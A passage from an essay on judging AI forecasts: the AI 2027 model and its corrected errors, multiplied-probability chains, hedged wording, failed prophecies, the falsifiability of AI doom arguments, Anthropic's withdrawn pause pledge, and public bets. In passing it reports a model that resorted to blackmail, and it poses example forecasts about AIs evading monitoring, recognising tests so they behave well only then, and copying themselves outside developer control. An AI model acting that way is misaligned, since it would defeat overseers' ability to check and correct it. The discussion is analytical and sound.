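The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each under a scheme that rewarded people for finding mistakes. In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published about six months after the critique, the AI Futures Project admitted several errors, including the graph. The most important was in the speed-up that titotal had found suspicious. Progress was supposed to rise from 1.1 times its speed without AI to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived, with only the part due to AI growing exponentially. Halfway there, it should have been 1.87 times its speed without AI, but the program made the whole figure grow exponentially, which gave 3.06.

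Fixing this mistake alone moved the median by about nine months. All the corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to 30 percent. The group pointed out that 30 percent is still substantial, but the corrected median no longer supports the date in the title.

They defended the superexponential curve and thought they should have given it more weight. Their main argument, which METR's researchers had also made, was that an AI able to complete any task a person can, however long, would by definition have an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. They also argued that very long tasks all depend on similar skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can do a 1,000-year task should need little improvement to do a 2,000-year one.

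If these arguments are right, growth must eventually speed up, but possibly too late to affect a forecast for 2027. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. When he later compared the difficulty of different tasks, his estimates implied that each doubling takes about 7 percent less effort than the one before between hours and weeks, and 30 percent less between weeks and years. He described these as rough intuitions and said the group had spent little time on other curves before publishing.

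The group had a better answer to the objection about nanoseconds. They argued that anyone who assumes a lower starting horizon should also assume a longer first doubling. On their curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling, so its horizon would not become infinite for more than 160 years. This makes the curve consistent, but the date still depends on the 10 percent figure, which nobody had measured.

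### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

The AI Futures Project has publicly graded the many dated predictions in its scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85 percent on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph. Readers who had seen only the graph would reasonably have concluded that progress was a third slower than predicted.

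By August the group put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They said their biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects, which apparently had not happened. The same people wrote and graded the predictions, so an outside grader might have scored them differently, but few other forecasters of advanced AI have published this much to grade.

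Their forecasts have moved in both directions. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to METR's measurements, which had risen faster than expected. The output therefore does change with the data, but it also changed with Kokotajlo's judgement, because he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one after a new model impressed him.

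In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of anchoring the forecast gave nearly the same date. One used time horizons, another the revenue of AI companies, and the third how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, a sensible precaution against the kind of tuning that produced the Bible code. But Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs for every method, so the errors in the three estimates could easily be correlated.

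The largest change came in November 2026, after METR reported on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the models' scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. With other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It thought that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

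In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. METR's two central figures imply about the same speed (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). With METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 and the same 80 percent, AI would be progressing only 1.08 times as fast.

All of the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. Yet less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up this large by November. They call this a failure of the model and have not settled on an explanation. One of their new forecasts keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate,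 and its median is February 2027. Because these futures were selected to fit the new data, the match does not show that the model works.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other people who moved their dates, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, though many sceptics remain. Much of this movement is due to the same METR report, so the new forecasts do not independently confirm one another. The scenario's date for the superhuman coder, March 2027, has not yet arrived.

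### Chains of multiplied probabilities

Some forecasts use no curve. They break an outcome into steps, give each step a probability and multiply. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in this way:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% |
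| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six steps | About 5% |

Critics can use the format to find exactly where they disagree. Someone who accepted every estimate except the third, and put that step at 80 percent, would get 10 percent for the whole chain. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

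It also makes low answers easy to reach, because every extra step lowers the product. Ten steps at 90 percent each give 35 percent. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50 percent chance at each and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won. A single result cannot refute a 2 percent forecast, but the later probabilities were probably too low, because a candidate who survives three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought and should have a higher chance at the fourth. A chain also covers only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith's 5 percent leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe.

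People who doubt that advanced AI is near have used the same method. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, multiplies ten probabilities to get a 0.4 percent chance. One of the lowest is a 16 percent chance that AI would become cheap enough to run. Raising that figure to 80 percent would raise the result to 2 percent. In the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, Kokotajlo recalls objecting that Sanders's median estimate of the computing cost was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above that of GPT-4. An outsider should be as wary of this 0.4 percent as of any high estimate built from guesses.

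Forum posts sometimes give the results of such models to two decimal places. Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.14 percent, but he stated each to the nearest 5 points. If each were up to 2.5 points higher or lower, the product could be from 3.9 to 6.6 percent, so even the first digit is uncertain.

The method of averaging can matter more than any single step. Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), took Carlsmith's steps, allowed for uncertainty about each of them and arrived at a risk of 1.6 percent. To see how uncertainty can seem to lower a risk, suppose that two estimates of the whole chain are equally plausible, 0.1 percent and 20 percent. Their ordinary average is about 10 percent. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the odds and taking the square root when there are two estimates. Here that gives:

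√(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6 percent

The two answers suit different situations. If 0.1 and 20 percent are the risks in two kinds of world, and we are equally likely to be in either, the chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent, because not knowing which world we are in does not make the dangerous one safer. If they are instead two forecasters' opinions, the geometric mean is a reasonable way to combine them and has worked well on some past questions. Critics of the essay objected that Bates was averaging over uncertainty about the world, which calls for the ordinary average. The objection does not affect his other point, that finding out which inputs are right would be valuable because most combinations gave a low risk and a few gave a very high one.

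### Whether a flawed model is worth publishing

Lifland has defended the *AI 2027* model as the "least bad" one. He argues that people have to act on some view of when advanced AI will arrive, even if they never state it. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that AI will not soon make the degree useless. His group thinks intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. It compares its work to war games about Taiwan, which help officials prepare although nobody expects them to predict a war exactly.

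*The practical value of flawed models*, a forum post responding to titotal, makes a similar argument. Its author doubted the superexponential curve so much that he set its probability to about zero when he tried the program. He still thinks that people who ignore AI are taking a risk too, and that saving less for a few years or starting a family later is a reasonable hedge. This is a good reason to prepare for early dates, but it applies to any forecast that gives them a fair chance, so it doesn't support this particular model. For his part, titotal advises people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and avoid any that would end badly if the forecast were wrong.

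A stronger defence is that others can attack a published model. Mowshowitz welcomed the exchange for this reason in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, saying that the way to get thoughtful criticism is to post a wrong answer at length and then improve it. The programming mistake supports him. Hundreds of people had commented on drafts of the scenario, but the error went unnoticed until outsiders with access to the code found it. If Kokotajlo had merely announced that he expected superhuman coders in 2027, nobody could have shown that part of his confidence came from a faulty formula.

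But the critique took a lot of work. Although the program had only about 300 lines, titotal's critique was almost as long as the write-up it examined, and he wrote it in his spare time. By then the scenario had reached a large audience, and the full reply came months later. Until someone does this work, a model with open code impresses readers just as much whether or not it is sound.

Outsiders who cannot read code need other people to check it for them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that institutions independent of the forecasters test influential models, challenge their main assumptions and compare their predictions with what happens. They note that the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from. Meanwhile, a reader can at least look for a published list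 of errors and see how far each correction moved the answer. In Lifland's case the date moved by more than two years, so nobody should have treated the original as accurate to within a year. Lifland himself had not, and his own median was 2030, partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found.

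## Conditional and hedged wording

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Scientists often attach conditions like this. Climate researchers, for example, forecast warming for a particular emissions path because they cannot know what governments will do. According to *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, climate scientists can also gain credibility with the public by expressing some uncertainty about their predictions, though only up to a point.

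Words like "if", "could" and "unless" are therefore credibility markers, and they cost nothing to copy. They appear in three quite different kinds of statement:

- **Conditional forecast:** "If the river passes six metres at the bridge, the lower town will flood within a day." Anyone can check both the condition and the outcome.
- **Empty hedge:** "The lower town could flood." Nothing that happens would contradict this.
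- **Condition added later:** "The town would have flooded if the wind had not changed." The forecaster had not mentioned the wind until the town stayed dry.

A conditional forecast works like a bet that both sides call off if the condition is not met. Suppose you pay a price p for a ticket that is worth 1 if the town floods, and you get your money back if the river stays below six metres. Your expected gain is:

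P(river passes six metres and town floods) − p × P(river passes six metres)

The bet is fair when its expected gain is zero. If the river has a 10 percent chance of passing six metres, and an 8 percent chance of both passing six metres and flooding the town, the fair price is 0.08 ÷ 0.10, or 0.80, which is the conditional probability of a flood if the river passes six metres. If the river stays below six metres that year, we get no evidence about whether 80 percent was right.

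Forecasters can use conditional wording to exaggerate their accuracy. Suppose someone makes 100 conditional warnings, the condition is met in five cases, and the predicted disaster follows in one of them. This person could claim to have been wrong only four times in 100, but only five of the warnings were tested, and one of those was right.

### Jonah and the failed dates

In the Bible, the prophet Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city has forty days left. They repent, and God spares them. Deuteronomy says that a prediction that does not come true did not come from God, so Jonah's prediction appears to fail that test.

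The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Testing Prophecy* explains how Jewish tradition judged failed prophecies. The medieval philosopher Maimonides held that a failed promise of good fortune discredits a prophet, but a failed forecast of disaster does not, because God may have forgiven the people or postponed the punishment. The essay concludes that anyone can foretell a calamity without risking their reputation.

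Christian commentators reached a similar view of Jonah. One of them, quoted in *J.R. Dummelow on the Contingent Nature of Biblical Prophecy* (2020), wrote that the "if" is implied "even when it is not expressed". This reading has a basis in the Book of Jeremiah, which states a general rule that God will spare a nation that gives up its evil ways. Reformed Answers' *False Prophets* therefore advises readers to consider how people responded to a prophecy before they call the prophet false. But the rule does not specify how much repentance is enough, so a defender can usually find some to explain why a prophecy failed.

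The date can be flexible too. Tiemeyer (2017) points out in *Peace for Our Time* that an enemy army did sack Nineveh in 612 BCE, more than a century after the story is set. A defender of Jonah can therefore say either that the threat lapsed or that it came true late. Later believers have borrowed the argument. A text on the Seventh-day Adventist site EGW Writings defends an unfulfilled prediction partly by arguing that Jonah, as far as the record shows, preached judgment without mentioning any way to avoid it.

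The best-known modern example comes from 1954. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed aliens sent her messages, predicted a great flood for 21 December and said flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When no saucers came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, had joined the group under cover. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that committed members kept their faith and started recruiting harder.

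Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, disputes this account, using Festinger's newly unsealed papers. The group had recruited eagerly before the date and broke up soon after it. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Riecken, whom members revered as "Brother Henry", had helped to bring about the famous message that the flood was off. He mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, and she wrote the message only after he came back and declared that his doubts had gone. Kelly's evidence about her two main followers is thinner. He found no record that they recanted, only that they did not promote the failed prediction in their later writing.

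In a wider review, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) argues that groups most often collapse after a failed prophecy, and that scholars have missed this because the surviving groups are easier to find. An excuse made after the predicted date may not persuade even the people who most want to believe it.

### What readers think "could" means

A hedge also hides how likely the speaker thinks something is. Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist, asked more than 5,000 people in an online quiz to put numbers on common phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulates the answers:

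| Phrase | Median answer | Range of the middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |

The people who took the probability quiz chose to do so, and most were native English speakers, so they do not represent the public. They disagreed most about the phrase "realistic possibility". Kucharski says in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that British officials define it as a 40 to 50 percent chance.

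Writers and readers may also understand the same word in systematically different ways. Juanchich et al. report that people typically take "possible" to mean about 50 percent, but use it for extreme outcomes with a 5 to 10 percent chance. The UN's climate panel defines "likely" as at least 66 percent, but according to Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), its reports also repeatedly use "can" and "could", which it has never defined.

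The vagueness of "could" makes a commentator's record hard to judge. Suppose a commentator says that each of ten unrelated disasters "could" happen within a year, and none does. If "could" means a 40 percent chance, the probability of ten misses is less than 1 percent, so the commentator was almost certainly exaggerating. If it means 5 percent, the probability is 60 percent, and the misses are unsurprising. A commentator who never gave a number can claim afterwards to have meant 5 percent, and can still take credit if one of the disasters happens. Several researchers cited by Teigen recommend putting a number beside the word, as in "likely (more than 66 percent)".

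### Whether the case for doom is falsifiable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a conditional forecast in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Nobody has built one yet, so our survival is no evidence against the claim, but it would be proven false if somebody built one that way and people survived.

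The claim would be easier to refute if it were more precise. It leaves open how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent, how much the methods would have to change before the warning no longer applied, and how soon everyone would die. Without agreement on these points, a defender could explain each year without a catastrophe by saying that the latest system was not a true superintelligence.

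In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that if the theory of AI doom predicts nothing about the weaker systems that already exist, it is unfalsifiable in practice. They don't require evidence from a superintelligence that kills people. They run Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate most work, so they have money at stake.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of misbehaviour by existing AI systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", as evidence that AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human. But their theory of "human drives" is as flexible as the theory of alien drives. People have done almost every kind of harm, so it is hard to imagine a chatbot misbehaving in a way that nobody could call human. New cases will not settle the matter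 unless each side says in advance what it expects the other to get wrong.

They also disagree about what a chatbot's good behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares think its friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by similar reasoning, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone. We ignore that possibility because we have long experience of coworkers who bring cookies. People now have plenty of experience with chatbots too, but none with systems that could overpower them. The dispute depends largely on how much we can learn about such systems from our experience with chatbots.

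Some defenders of the warnings reply that a forecast can be tested only against a rival forecast. People who predicted capable, goal-directed AI agents could have been proved wrong, and those who thought such systems were a lifetime away proved right. An optimist who expected the same agents but a happy ending would have made the same predictions as they did until the end, so nothing before then could favor either view. This is a fair point about two theories that make the same predictions, but it does not excuse a theory that is compatible with everything, such as "the sky could be green or not green".

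A reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to their insistence on empirical evidence. Theoretical arguments can indeed be good reasons for caution. For example, an engineer may reject a bridge design before anyone builds it, and can justify this with equations that have worked for other bridges. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, rely heavily on parables and an analogy with evolution, which makes it harder to identify exactly which premise to test.

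### Hedged reassurance

Barnett and colleagues also hedge. They write that unless AI goes instantaneously from being too weak to resist control to being able to destroy humanity, "we should presumably still be able to make AIs safer" by finding and fixing problems. A three-week change would not be instantaneous, but it might leave no time for fixes. If a disaster happened, Barnett and colleagues could say that people could have prevented it but didn't.

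Anyone who calls the risks of AI "manageable" can make the same excuse. After a catastrophe, they could still say that the risk had been manageable and that people had failed to manage it.

Barnett and colleagues support their optimism with evidence, pointing out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released them, noticed problems and patched them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny that people can improve weak systems, but they think the methods will have to work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat humanity, when nobody can correct a mistake. Both sides could therefore learn something from whether fixes that work on one model keep working on more capable ones.

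### Companies' promises to pause

A company can also use "if" to make a promise. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such policies became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

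Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on, this "could" make the world less safe. Anthropic also said the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Strictly speaking, a company breaks a conditional promise only if the condition is met and it does not act. Anthropic withdrew the promise, so outsiders can no longer learn whether it would have kept it. In a proper bet, by contrast, neither side can withdraw alone after agreeing to the terms.

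A company that never intended to pause could have made the same promise in 2023, received credit for it, and withdrawn it when it became inconvenient. The promise was therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do, even if it was sincere. Anthropic's reason for the change may be sound, since a careful company that pauses could lose its influence over the others. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and could have made the pause depend on what they did. Its claim that pausing could make the world less safe is also a hedged conditional that nobody can check unless a leading developer pauses.

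To its credit, Anthropic announced the change openly and keeps the old versions of the policy on its website. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Given that ambiguity, Anthropic could have left its promise in place and decided that no model had reached the thresholds, which would have been harder to detect.

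Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. These could tell outsiders more about the company's models, but they do not replace a promise to stop. A stronger promise would name the test, the score that triggers a pause and the people who decide whether a model has reached it. It could also require a year's public notice before the company withdrew it.

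### Two vague statements made testable

"Unless governments act, AI could escape human control" is a typical vague warning. A resolvable version, with made-up probabilities, might be:

> If the United States has no federal law by the end of 2027 requiring independent safety tests before the release of any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, there is a 20 percent chance that the UK AI Security Institute will confirm during 2028 or 2029 that an AI system has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control and run there for a week without anyone instructing it to. If there is such a law, the chance is 10 percent.

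The second probability removes Jonah's excuse. The forecaster has something at stake whether or not Congress acts.

A typical vague reassurance is "The risks are manageable, because companies fix problems as they find them." It could become:

> If the UK AI Security Institute reports in 2027 that a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI evaded monitoring in more than 1 percent of trials, there is a 90 percent chance that within a year the same company will release a model that scores higher on a capability test named today and evades monitoring in less than 0.1 percent of new trials.

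The trials have to be new because a company could otherwise train its model to pass the old ones. Some models can also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, so both sides would need to agree beforehand on how the institute should check for this. If the institute reports no such evasion in 2027, the forecast is void and the optimist gets no credit. If it does report evasion and the company then fails to fix the problem, the odds shift fivefold towards a doubter who had given the company a 50 percent chance of fixing it. A successful fix would shift the odds towards the optimist by a factor of 1.8.

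## Public bets

Suppose the optimist who gives a company a 90 percent chance of fixing its model meets the doubter who gives it 50 percent. If they bet, they have to write down terms that both accept, and each has a reason to look for loopholes. The loser pays and is publicly shown to be wrong. A bet is harder to fake than an opinion because someone who only states an opinion faces none of this.

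A person who risks s to win w can expect to gain only if their probability of winning, p, is high enough:

p × w > (1 − p) × s, which means p > s ÷ (s + w)

If the optimist risks $300 to win $100, the bet is profitable on average only if the chance of a fix is above 75 percent. The doubter, who risks $100 to win $300, needs the chance of failure to be above 25 percent. By their own estimates, the optimist expects to gain $60 and the doubter $100, so both should accept. An onlooker who sees the optimist accept can infer that the optimist's estimate is probably above 75 percent, but not that it is 90 percent.

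The odds offered determine who has reason to bet. Gwern complains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that Long Bets, a website for public wagers, allows only even odds. Someone who gives a disaster a 20 percent chance may be very worried about it but should refuse an even bet that it will happen, because the break-even probability is 50 percent.

### Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that natural resources would become cheaper. Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford ecologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, accepted with two colleagues. They chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, but Simon's possible loss had no limit.

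All five prices fell, and Ehrlich owed $576.07, according to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. He paid, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that awards a prize in Simon's honour, complains in *Betting on the Future* that Ehrlich never conceded the underlying point.

Ehrlich had some reason not to. With the same five metals, he would have won in 61 of the 99 ten-year periods that began between 1900 and 1998. These periods overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 99 independent tests, but they show that Simon was lucky in his starting date. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that, after inflation, only copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980, but three of the five metals cost more in 2024 than in 1900. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* reports data scientist Hannah Ritchie's conclusion that the prices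 had not changed dramatically between 1900 and 2022.

The choice of measure matters as much as the date. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second bet, covering 1994 to 2004, on trends such as the amount of fertile cropland per person. Simon refused. *Truth Serum* quotes an analysis according to which Ehrlich and Schneider would have won. But population growth almost guaranteed that cropland per person would shrink, whether or not people ate better. The metal prices used in the first bet were also a poor measure of whether humanity was heading for disaster, so neither bet could have settled the argument between Ehrlich and Simon.

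### Betting on the end of the world

A person who is certain that everyone will die next year gains nothing from an ordinary bet on it, because nobody would be alive to pay or collect. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The optimist pays first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if the world survives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan's post *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms. Caplan paid $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface.

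To see what the bet reveals, let r be the yearly return, after inflation, for which Yudkowsky would be willing to postpone spending if he were sure to survive. Let p be his probability of doom. The $100 is then worth more to him than the repayment if:

p > 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2

In 2026 Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, took a similar bet. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. That date was a little under four years away, rounded up to four in the table.

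| Real interest rate (r) | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet | Break-even chance of doom, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |

Yudkowsky's acceptance could therefore mean that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 50 percent, or only above 6 percent. Both readings assume that he had no better way to get the money. A bank loan would also go unpaid if everyone died, and someone who could borrow at 3 percent after inflation would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200. That person should prefer the bank loan however likely they think doom is.

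The same is true for Caplan, whose other investments would also be worthless after an extinction. He describes the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. Money may not have been Yudkowsky's main motive either. He was impressed by Caplan's record of winning bets, and had Caplan announce that Yudkowsky hoped to exploit that record to save the world.

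Colbourn's terms are much worse for the pessimist, since they amount to borrowing at 19 percent a year or more after inflation. He had already made a larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. His opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which Colbourn supports, and Colbourn must repay a larger sum if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. In the discussion of that bet, he said he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10 percent interest. If he could still borrow at that rate in 2026, a loan would have been cheaper than Caplan's offer. He presumably accepted the offer partly to show that he meant what he said, which will cost him money if he is wrong.

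Caplan says that until 2026 nobody except Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him. He also asks why people who expect doom don't borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. Some may not believe their own forecasts. But a person who gives doom a 50 percent chance sees an equal chance of surviving, and such debts would then ruin them. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe will also need money and a good reputation if the effort succeeds.

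### Bets on AI progress

Bets on nearer events avoid the problem of collecting winnings. In 2022 Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky published their disagreement about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

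Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, onlookers who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, because he had thought the result twice as likely (0.16 ÷ 0.08). If none did, Christiano should get about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky (0.92 ÷ 0.84). Christiano later agreed with a commenter that this was too large an update for a question neither man had studied carefully.

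In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The results favoured Yudkowsky, though one commenter doubted that OpenAI's met the exact terms. The deadline was also unclear. Christiano explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the 2025 contest, but Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of the year. Both could have claimed to be right if the first gold-level AI had appeared that autumn.

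The medal also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder. With slightly different problems, the same AI systems could have missed the medal, and Christiano could have won the bet. Yudkowsky's win is modest evidence that he judged the pace of AI mathematics better, and has little bearing on whether AI will kill anyone. The two men had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but could not find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

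In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of current AI methods, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

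At these odds Brundage needs to be more than 91 percent confident (20,000 ÷ 22,000), while Marcus needs only a 9 percent chance of being right. The bet is therefore evidence that Brundage is very confident, but it reveals almost nothing about Marcus's confidence, as both men warn their readers. It is weaker evidence than it appears because, according to a footnote, each man has promised to donate his own sum whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

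In early 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. At the end of that year, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had done more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had done any. He was judging his own bet, and his count is out of date because AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. The bet is still open, and a panel of judges will have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book.

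Several other bets bear on how fast AI will change the world:

- Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later criticised the case for doom as unfalsifiable, offered even odds that at most one of several AI milestones would occur before 2026. On *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market, traders at one point gave them an 8 percent chance.
- Scott Alexander bet in June 2022 that within three years AI would be able to draw complicated scenes with every object in the right place. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reports that it met the conditions.
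- Two forum users bet on an AI market crash by the end of 2026, which they defined by revenue thresholds for leading companies. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* also gives their probabilities, about 25 percent and 4 percent, so readers need not guess them from the odds.
- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, will win $5,000 if AI transforms the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Under the terms published by Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan is both his opponent and the judge.

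### What interest rates imply

Investors who buy long-term government bonds are making a much larger bet, as Caplan's remark about interest rates suggests. They are betting that they will be alive to spend the money and will still want it.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that these investors did not expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They started from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

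r = ρ + σg

Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, which includes their chance of dying, g is the economy's growth rate, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady spending. People have less reason to save now if they expect AI to make them rich, and no reason to save if they expect it to kill them, so lenders would demand higher interest in either case.

With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. At the end of 2022 the real rate on both 10-year and 30-year US bonds was 1.6 percent. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong, in which case people who expected it soon could profit by betting that rates would rise.

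The argument works better against people who are nearly certain than against people who see a modest risk. Under the same theory, a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years would add about 7 percentage points to the 10-year rate, which would be hard to miss. A 10 percent chance would add only about 1 point, because lenders would want roughly 11 percent more over the whole decade. A 10 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent immediately would add about the same. Rates often move by that much for other reasons.

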